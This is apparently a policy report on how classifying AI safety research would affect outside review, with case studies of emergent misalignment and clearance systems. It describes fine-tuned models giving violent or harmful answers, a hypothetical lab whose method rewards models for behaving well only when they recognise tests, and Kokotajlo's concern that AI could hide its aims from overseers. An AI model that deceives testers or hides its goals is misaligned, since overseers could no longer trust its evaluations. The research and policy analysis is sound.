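When a company publishes a safety finding, it informs its rivals, but also university groups, nonprofit testers and foreign institutes that may spot a mistake in it. Classification would end much of that exchange, which is already limited because companies withhold a good deal without any government order.

### What companies publish

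Nobody outside AI companies knows how much safety research they leave unpublished. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human judgements, and 19 were about interpretability. Only one was about a model that researchers had made to misbehave so that they could study it, and none were about keeping control of a model that its developer cannot trust. The companies have since published on both subjects, but in 2024 Delaney and colleagues thought that work on models made to misbehave might progress slowly without support from governments, universities or charities.

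*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Company research had shifted toward alignment and testing before release, and away from problems that appear in use, such as bias. Outside researchers can't easily fill that gap, because the companies hold the data on how people use their models.

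A Stanford team led by John Ioannidis found a much broader reluctance to publish. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 52.4 percent of 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion had never led a research paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more. But the study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covered all AI research rather than safety research specifically. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) notes that it also left out blog posts and technical reports. Companies release much of their safety work in those forms.

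The evidence that companies hold back safety research is mostly anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who said that some of it is never published, partly for public relations reasons, or is published only after a long embargo. It also gives more innocent explanations, including lack of time and the risk that a result could help attackers.

Published test results can be incomplete too. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, told reporters in September 2026 that companies' evaluations may not have represented how they used the models internally, sometimes without safeguards (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

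### Who can look inside a model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can question a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. White-box access covers all the model's internal activity and allows fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on more examples.

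Evaluators usually got black-box access, little technical information and a few days for testing. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues warned that such limits can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability, or to overestimate one because they have no time to repeat the test.

A few organizations got more access in 2026. In June OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

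In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, staff from the four organizations may see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and may talk to the engineers responsible (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but Huo (2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) wrote that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. A month before the announcement, Reuters had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

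Most outside researchers have no such agreement. They work with published papers, the models that companies sell to the public, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### What each degree of classification would remove

The table below assumes that the government has gained control over companies' research through contracts or a new law. Each column adds to the secrecy of the one before it.

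| What researchers need | What they can do with it | Safety findings classified | Training methods classified too | Models classified too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' papers | Check and extend the results | Lost where classified | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Queries to a company's model | Test how it behaves | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Fine-tuning of a company's model | Test how training changes it | Kept | Kept if the company still offers it | Lost |
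| Weights of a company's model | Explain its behaviour | Selected evaluators, as now | Probably cleared evaluators only | Cleared evaluators only |
| Training records | Trace a fault to its cause | Selected evaluators, as now | Cleared evaluators only | Cleared evaluators only |
| Open-weight models already released | All of the above except tracing causes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Classifying only the findings would leave outsiders with the same models but less idea of what to look for. They could still discover a fault independently and publish it. Classifying the models would do much more damage, because it would stop outsiders from finding what the companies had missed.

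### How outsiders found emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI, reported an odd result from fine-tuning the company's GPT-4o model on 6,000 requests for Python programming help, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The examples came from a dataset that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic.

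The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

The effect varied across questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) pointed out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

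Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models did not become malicious when fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, later examined how an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, would learn from the insecure code with and without a legitimate purpose. Although the code was identical, the two sets of examples often pushed the model's weights in unrelated or even opposite directions. The model was therefore responding to what the request implied about the assistant's intentions, as well as to the code.

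### What OpenAI found inside the model

OpenAI published its own study in June 2025, four months after the outside report. Wang and colleagues first reproduced the result with insecure code. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. All of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

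To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then turned up each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model began to misbehave, and ten features stood out.

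The most powerful feature, a "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down reduced the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. In some cases the researchers could use the feature to detect misalignment before it was visible in the model's answers.

The damage was also easy to repair. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code to zero. OpenAI credited Betley's team, recommended open models that other outsiders had made for studying the effect, and continued the work itself. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) developed the method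 further.

Outsiders noticed the behaviour, but only OpenAI, or someone it admitted, could have examined GPT-4o's internals, because the company has not released the weights. Insiders with that access then explained much of the behaviour. OpenAI might have found the effect on its own, or might even have known of it already, as IBM had with differential cryptanalysis. But its paper presents the work as an extension of the outside discovery.

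### What later researchers corrected

Giordani thought the fine-tuning had uncovered existing behaviour instead of creating new behaviour. In his tests, the fine-tuned Qwen model assigned a violent answer about the same probability as the raw version, which had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Results from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI count partly against this explanation. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became just as misaligned. But that version had still been trained to be helpful, and fine-tuning could have eroded that training.

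To test how general the effect was, Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, and collected over a million answers. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which they asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. The version trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

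They also found a simple remedy, which is to stop training early. The models had usually learned the coding task well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the task performance. A developer can do this without understanding the model's internal features.

Most studies of emergent misalignment had kept the original approach, in which an AI judge scores answers to a few dozen questions or fewer, so their results depended heavily on the choice of questions and judge. Domingues and colleagues developed a test that uses 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They found that models with almost the same overall score misbehaved in quite different ways. Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment.

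| Step | What it required | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues released the work behind the coding examples | Freedom to publish | Classifying the finding |
| Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o | Fine-tuning access | Classifying the model |
| Betley's team published the result | Freedom to publish | A contract or a new law, since ordinary classification does not reach private work |
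| OpenAI searched inside GPT-4o | The weights, and a reason to look | Nothing directly, but without the outside report it might not have looked |
| OpenAI published the features and the repair | Freedom to publish | Classifying the finding |
| Other outsiders tested and corrected the claims | The earlier papers and open models | Classifying the findings, if that had kept the papers from them |

If the government had classified GPT-4o, the second step would have failed, and the other steps probably would have too. If it had classified only OpenAI's findings, outside researchers would still have made their discovery, but other developers would not have learned about the toxic persona feature or OpenAI's fix.

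### An illustration: many outsiders or a few insiders

A flaw in a claim is more likely to be found when more people check the claim independently. Suppose that n people do so, and each has the same probability p of finding the flaw. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Any value of p used here is hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often a reviewer of AI safety research finds a real flaw.

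| Reviewers | Chance that each finds the flaw | Chance that someone finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 outsiders | 1% | 99% |
| 20 insiders | 1% | 18% |
| 20 insiders with better access | 5% | 64% |

Better access helps a great deal, since 20 insiders who each have a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw do about as well as 100 outsiders who each have a 1 percent chance. But to match all 500 outsiders, each insider would need a 22 percent chance.

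The weak point is the assumption that reviewers work independently. Suppose that half of all flaws show up only in training records, which no outsider can see, and that each outsider has a 2 percent chance of finding any of the others. Each outsider's average chance of finding a flaw is still 1 percent, but 500 outsiders together would now find only about half of the flaws, fewer than the 20 insiders would, and adding another 500 would make almost no difference.

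Shared habits have a similar effect. If the 500 outsiders belonged to ten schools of thought, and everyone within a school always noticed the same things, they would be only as effective as ten independent reviewers, with a 10 percent chance of success. Emergent misalignment research had some of this problem because most of the teams that studied it used much the same test. Insiders may be even more alike, since they work for the same managers with the same tools. If 20 insiders were only as effective as four independent reviewers, their chance of success would fall from 64 percent to about 19 percent.

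Inside and outside researchers are most useful together because they miss different things. If outsiders could not see half the flaws but insiders had a 5 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the combined group would find a flaw 82 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly lists protection against "blind spots" among the benefits of outside assessment.

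The calculation leaves out the work of investigating mistaken criticism. If each of 500 outsiders had a 1 percent chance of reporting a flaw that did not exist, the company would have about five false reports to check. It also assumes that someone acts on the correct report. The Energy Department's specialists were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but most agencies disagreed with them.

### Researchers without the right passport

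Classification would also exclude people by nationality. Normally only American citizens can hold a clearance. Agencies can grant limited access to foreigners with rare skills, but seldom do.

There appears to be no public count of how many AI safety researchers are foreign nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Not everyone with a Chinese degree is a Chinese citizen, and some of these researchers have since become Americans, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller than these figures might suggest, though still likely to be large. Others live abroad, including Schreiber and Goldstein in Jerusalem and Domingues and colleagues in Zurich, and would need an agreement between their own government and Washington.

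Rules aimed at foreigners can also stop Americans from working. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models barred only foreign nationals, but the company disabled both models for everyone (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). The security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in his industry saw any factual basis for the measure (WPXI, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

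By September, Britain's AI Security Institute had less access to new models, and so fewer chances to find vulnerabilities in them. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organization outside the United States. The restrictions were not uniform, since the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

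### Could open models take their place?

Defenders of classification can reply that outsiders would still have open-weight models, the best of which may be only about four months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. For some purposes, open-weight models are better than a company's own models. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each open model every five steps of training and could see when misalignment began. They could not do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide the intermediate copies.

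Their results also show the limits of this substitute. Both models that consistently became misaligned had more than 200 billion weights. A university group that could afford to train only small models on insecure code might have concluded that there was no effect. Smaller models can become misaligned too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which bad medical advice misaligned a model with 32 billion weights about 42 percent of the time. But if some faults appear first in the largest models, outsiders may not see them until the companies have deployed those models.

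The lag of a few months measures capability, and a model can match another's test scores after quite different training. If the invented laboratory kept its faulty training method secret, an open model trained differently would not necessarily learn to deceive its testers. Outsiders could study the open model for years without finding the laboratory's problem.

The supply of open models is also uncertain. The two that became misaligned consistently came from Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which could stop releasing weights. A US government worried enough to classify American companies' models might also restrict new open releases, as Gladstone AI suggested in 2024. Researchers could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become more outdated every month.

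### Could AI systems do the reviewing?

Companies already use AI systems for part of their safety research. These systems do not need a clearance and can run thousands of experiments inside a secure building. Wang and colleagues used one OpenAI model to help interpret the features they found and another to grade answers. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that in 13 percent of attempts, an AI agent found the cause of a problem planted in a model. The success rate rose to 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts.

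Extra attempts help, but copies of one model are not independent reviewers. Schreiber and Goldstein asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same answers more than once, and it gave identical scores 94 percent of the time. It agreed only moderately with a model from another company. A company that ran its own model as a reviewer a thousand times might therefore get little more than one opinion. It could add other companies' models, but if those models were classified too, it would need permission to use them.

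AI reviewers also make mistakes in investigations where accuracy matters most. According to Gioino, Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to examine the records of OpenAI's misbehaving agents in 2026 were "super, super unreliable". Better models may fix this, but they would not fix the problem of a reviewer that shares the fault it is looking for. That could happen if the invented laboratory used its deceptive training method on a model and then asked that model to check the others.

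## What would compartmentation do inside a secret AI project?

A secret AI project that shut out most outside researchers would depend on its own staff to find faults, and its security plan would probably limit what those staff could share with each other. Engineers who know the training methods hold the secrets that rivals most want. Safety testers can do much of their work by prompting the finished model, so a security officer would see little reason to tell them how it was trained. The officials who decide on deployment need the test results, but they could read a summary without learning much about the training or the tests.

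Some separation improves safety. Engineers who know the test questions may train the model to pass them, even unintentionally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that judgements about which risks to accept can distort estimates of how large the risks are. The council wanted a clear distinction between the two tasks but did not recommend giving them to entirely separate staff, who might stop talking to each other. Neither concern justifies hiding the training method from the testers.

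Suppose the invented laboratory becomes part of such a project. Its engineers know that their method rewards a model for behaving well whenever it recognizes a test. Its testers know that all their questions follow the same format. A deployment official knows that the model will run unsupervised on a government network. Each fact looks manageable alone, but anyone who knew all three would have good reason to stop the deployment.

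### How AI companies divide their secrets

AI companies already practise compartmentation without any government order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company told staff about each model design change that made training more efficient only if they needed to know. Very few people could leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. He thought that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret was guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy. He did not say whether Anthropic restricted safety findings in the same way.

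Under OpenAI's "information tenting" policy, only employees cleared for the o1 reasoning model could discuss it in shared offices while the company was developing it in 2024, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the restrictions slowed collaboration, but nobody has published a measure of the delay. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the original report relied on unnamed people close to the company.

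Other accounts describe a much more open company. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI guarded a few flagship projects closely and the rest loosely. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, so access may narrow.

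A dispute that autumn was over information that both safety researchers and competitors want. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had warned colleagues that new designs might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

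A model's design affects how well people can test it. Testers learn a lot from reasoning models' working notes, and a different design might make those notes less informative or remove them. But Anthropic's agreement to give METR "employee-like access" excludes model designs, because the company considers them especially likely to leak. An evaluator could therefore know a lot about a model's behaviour without knowing that its successor will be harder to test.

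### An illustration: three facts in five compartments

Even a few compartments can separate the facts that someone needs to recognize a hazard. Suppose k such facts each land at random in one of c compartments. Wherever one fact lands, each of the other k − 1 has a 1/c chance of landing in the same place, so the chance that one compartment holds them all is (1/c)ᵏ⁻¹. With three facts and five compartments, that chance is 4 percent. It falls to 1 percent if there are ten compartments, or to 0.8 percent if there are still five but a fourth fact is needed.

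A project could appoint reviewers who see more than one compartment. The table counts both the reviewers and the ordinary staff of each compartment.

| Reviewers | What each reviewer sees | Chance that someone can see all three facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% |
| One | Four of the five compartments | 52% |
| Ten, one for each possible pair of compartments | Two compartments | 52% |
| Ten, one for each possible set of three | Three compartments | 100% |
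| One | All five compartments | 100% |

If a single reviewer is denied access to one compartment, the chance that the reviewer can see all the facts falls by nearly half. Ten reviewers who each see only two compartments would do as well. Three facts land in three different compartments 48 percent of the time (4/5 × 3/5), and in the other 52 percent at least one of the ten can see all three.

A foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit someone who can see every compartment. If each reviewer had a 1 percent chance of being a spy, a project with one reviewer who saw everything would have a 1 percent risk of losing all its secrets. With ten reviewers who each saw three of five compartments, the chance of having at least one spy would be almost 10 percent, and that spy could take three-fifths of the secrets. Wider access increases the danger of theft in both cases.

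Managers of real projects usually put related work together instead of scattering facts at random, so for many hazards the chance of recognition is better than 4 percent. But if a project deliberately separated training, testing and deployment, the invented laboratory's three facts would always be in three different compartments, and no ordinary staff member could see them all.

Access is also not enough on its own. The CIA's weapons analysts had the warnings about Curveball and explained them away. A reviewer with thousands of documents might not notice which three belonged together.

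### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would leave too few people to judge whether a very capable model was safe. He guessed that companies already had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to automate their research. They would then need fewer human researchers, which would make the secret easier to keep.

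A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thought these leaders would want the president on their side, partly because he would then see a whistleblower as a traitor. But the president could not judge the technical evidence himself and would hesitate to consult many experts, because any of them might leak.

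This matters most, in his view, because some faulty AI systems would try to hide their faults. Engineers can learn from an ordinary failure and try again, but a single system that hid its aims could cause a catastrophe if people had already given it wide permissions. He therefore thought secret development would most likely produce an AI that its overseers wrongly believed was safe. Even if the AI were safe, a tiny group would control it and might use it to seize power.

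Kokotajlo had opposed openness because he feared it would intensify competition. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would discover the project whatever Americans did to hide it. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had kept its work from Congress but not from Stalin.

He proposed a compromise that would keep the weights closed. Companies would publish their best internal results once their models reached certain scores, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they were still using internally. They would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that their work was acceptably safe, and let employees criticize it in public without approval. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the safety case.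 The small group would still make the decisions, but more people could see and challenge its reasoning.

Kokotajlo's argument is a forecast, and he said he was not confident in it. The claim that rivals would learn the secrets anyway is more persuasive about the Chinese government than about smaller companies, which have no intelligence service but could learn from the published results. He accepted that some dangerous people would also find out about new capabilities sooner. But his concern about the number of reviewers does not depend on what rivals know, and it applies to careful projects as well as reckless ones.

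### A design for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse considered how to reduce the risks if the American government took direct control of AGI development. She based her proposals on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She did not report how many experts she interviewed, how she chose them or where they disagreed, so readers cannot tell how widely experts support each proposal. She took no position on whether the government should start such a project, and excluded the danger of concentrated power from her study.

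| Safety feature | What it would do | Effect on who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed capability | Carries findings from technical teams to leaders, auditors and risk monitors |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee stop a training run at first, with senior approval for longer pauses | Lets a person act before others have the full evidence |
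| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to approve or reject major steps | Brings evidence from several teams before one group |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety methods and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Adds two groups that look across the project |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights | Keeps people who assess rivals apart from developers who might want to exaggerate the threat |
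| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with international limits on AI | Lets people with lower clearances, and perhaps foreigners, take part |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | Gives human reviewers time to follow it |

Some of these features would help prevent the kind of ignorance that put Oak Ridge at risk. The safety, audit and risk teams might meet weekly. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to an expert panel anonymously by having someone else present the case. For emergencies, she suggested copying CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

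The reporting rules work best for dangers that someone has already listed. In the invented laboratory, neither a reward for good behaviour during tests nor a standard question format is a dangerous capability, so the rules would not require staff to report either one. The board might notice the connection between them, but Hastings-Woodhouse would give it the same access as on-site contractors. In a compartmented project, that access would be enough only if the contractors could see every compartment.

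Letting any technical employee stop a training run creates another security problem, because a saboteur could do it too. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. The project could instead require employees to ask the auditors or risk monitors for a pause, which would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. The colleague who carried out the pause would have no contact with the model, so it could not persuade them to keep it running.

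Before the project trained a new model or widened its use, technical teams would have to present a safety case, and a large majority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably mean stopping, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat China might not accept that, but it would find the board harder to ignore if Congress made the board's decisions binding, as she recommended.

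These proposals only partly answer Kokotajlo. They would give safety experts real power, but the experts would still be few and would depend on the project for information.

### Could one project pool what rivals now hide?

Supporters of a single project can reply that competition already divides AI safety knowledge into compartments. If three facts about a hazard were scattered at random among five companies that shared nothing, the chance that one company had all three would again be 4 percent. Merging the companies and letting their safety researchers talk freely would raise it to 100 percent, and dividing the merged project into five compartments would return it to 4 percent. This comparison exaggerates the companies' isolation, because they publish some of their findings. But it shows that a merger helps only if it removes more barriers than the project's security plan creates.

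In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together at heavily secured sites. He argued that this could be safer and more secure than separate projects run by large companies or individual countries, though he thought the institutions he proposed might take years or decades to build.

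A single government project could also set one threshold for pausing without worrying about American competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that a company may weaken its safety rules if it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, and that Anthropic's policy allowed for this. The benefit of a single project would shrink if its leaders believed that China was close behind.

To spread safety knowledge, the project would have to let safety researchers discuss training methods and test results across teams, much as Los Alamos let its scientists talk to one another on site. Many foreign researchers could not get clearances, so the project would also have to find a way to keep them. Otherwise it could lose some of the people who understood the files it got from the companies.

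The project would also need to maintain different approaches. Companies that train and test their models differently can reveal faults in one another's methods, and a merged project that settled on one method would lose that comparison. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended a separate team for each line of alignment research, with regular meetings between them. That would preserve some variety, but project leaders in a hurry would be tempted to close the teams whose work seemed least promising.

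Pooling would give the project's staff the safety findings that companies now keep private, but people outside the project would lose whatever the companies would otherwise have published. Whether this was a net gain would depend on how much safety knowledge is now private, which nobody outside the companies knows.

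## Can researchers with clearances keep the knowledge moving?

A secret AI project could let some outside experts with clearances review its work. American nuclear weapons programs have relied on such reviewers for decades, and government experts with clearances have tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Cleared reviewers have corrected some important technical judgements, but they can seldom tell other researchers what they learned. An expert without a clearance may also wait most of a year for access.

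### From nomination to report

Suppose an agency has classified the invented laboratory's finding about deceptive models, and a university researcher could show that the finding is mistaken. She can't apply for a clearance on her own. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor her, and her university would normally need a facility clearance, which allows an organization to do classified work. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the sponsor must show that the organization needs classified information for a specific contract. The organization then has 20 days to submit its documents, and officials check its whole chain of ownership for foreign control. A nonprofit that tests AI models might need sponsorship from the agency it hoped to criticize.

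Investigators then check the researcher's background, and other officials decide whether to trust her. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported average times for defence contractors in September 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Older figures look better partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gave waits of 92 days for Secret clearances and 205 for Top Secret across the government in late 2025. It is hard to tell whether waits are getting longer. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate,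 and that much of what officials reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the time taken.

A Pentagon official said that 98 percent of clearance cases end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), so the main obstacle is the time a clearance takes. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight times as long as the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for reviewing a covered model before its first limited release. But someone who already has a clearance can move to another organization within the Pentagon after a check of about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. An agency that wanted outside help with AI would therefore have to get a panel of experts cleared in advance, before it knew what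 to ask them.

The researcher also needs a secure facility to work in. Contractors told the committee that officials take 12 to 18 months to accredit one. If her university began that process only after she got a Top Secret clearance, she would wait 20 to 26 months in all. A pilot program lets universities rent classified computer systems instead of building their own, which could remove much of the delay.

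Even when a researcher has a clearance, whoever holds the finding must decide that she needs to know it, and she must be admitted separately to any compartment it is in. Contractors complained that the procedure for nominating their staff for access to Sensitive Compartmented Information had not improved in over a year, although an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent.

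Her report goes to the sponsor. If she later wants to publish something related, she may have to submit it for prepublication review, in which officials look for classified information and can demand cuts. Under the standard agreement for Sensitive Compartmented Information, this duty lasts for life, and the government promises an answer within 30 working days. But reviews can take much longer: Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to review his book about the torture of prisoners. An academic who publishes several papers a year might give up the subject, especially if she could no longer remember which ideas she picked up in the secure room.

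Foreign researchers face stricter limits. Agencies occasionally grant them limited access for a particular project, but investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. For contractors' staff, this access goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data. It is also limited to information that the United States could release to the person's own government, which rules out most useful work for a Chinese citizen, even one who has spent a whole career at an American university. Citizens of close allies have another route, because their own governments can clear them and share information under a treaty or security agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute could send staff that way if Washington agreed.

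### JASON

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have advised the American government since 1960. They choose their own members, hold clearances and keep their university jobs, so an official who dislikes their conclusions can't end their careers. They do much of their work in the summer, on questions that agencies pay them to study.

One such question was how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, known as pits, would last. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and officials had estimated a life of 45 to 60 years. Los Alamos and the other weapons design laboratory, Livermore in California, spent years measuring the effects and raised their estimate for most pits to at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that, as far as plutonium aging was concerned, most types would last more than a century. It also published an unclassified summary, which opponents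 of a large new pit factory could cite in Congress. The laboratories did most of the science, but they might have gained from a new factory, so a long estimate was more convincing when independent reviewers supported it.

JASON returned to the question in 2019 with a study that Defense Daily described as classified. In an unclassified letter, the group said that the government had not given research on plutonium aging enough priority in the previous decade, and urged it to resume making pits as soon as possible. As a standing panel, JASON could compare what officials had done with earlier reviewers' advice.

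JASON also came up with an idea that astronomers badly needed. Air blurs a telescope's view, and a flexible mirror can correct the blur if astronomers can measure it using a bright star nearby. In 1982 the physicist William Happer proposed making an artificial star by shining a laser at sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. The Air Force uses such a laser to take sharper pictures of passing spy satellites, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. The Air Force kept the work secret until 1991. Two astronomers in France published the basic idea of a laser star in 1985, so outsiders had the principle by then, but secrecy kept the Air Force's experimental results from them.

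JASON depends on sponsors for its questions and its money. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding the group after JASON refused to admit members DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office took over, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* reported that the Pentagon let that contract lapse in 2019. Other agencies commissioned studies through the same contract, and Physics World reported that the cancellation threatened three studies for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories. Steven Aftergood speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part in the cancellation.

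The NNSA kept JASON going with a temporary $5 million contract. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The episode shows that JASON had powerful supporters, but that one office could nearly close it without having to respond to its findings.

### How Los Alamos caught a mistake at Livermore

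The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Scientists at each laboratory have the clearances and skills to check the other's work, and they take some professional pride in finding mistakes.

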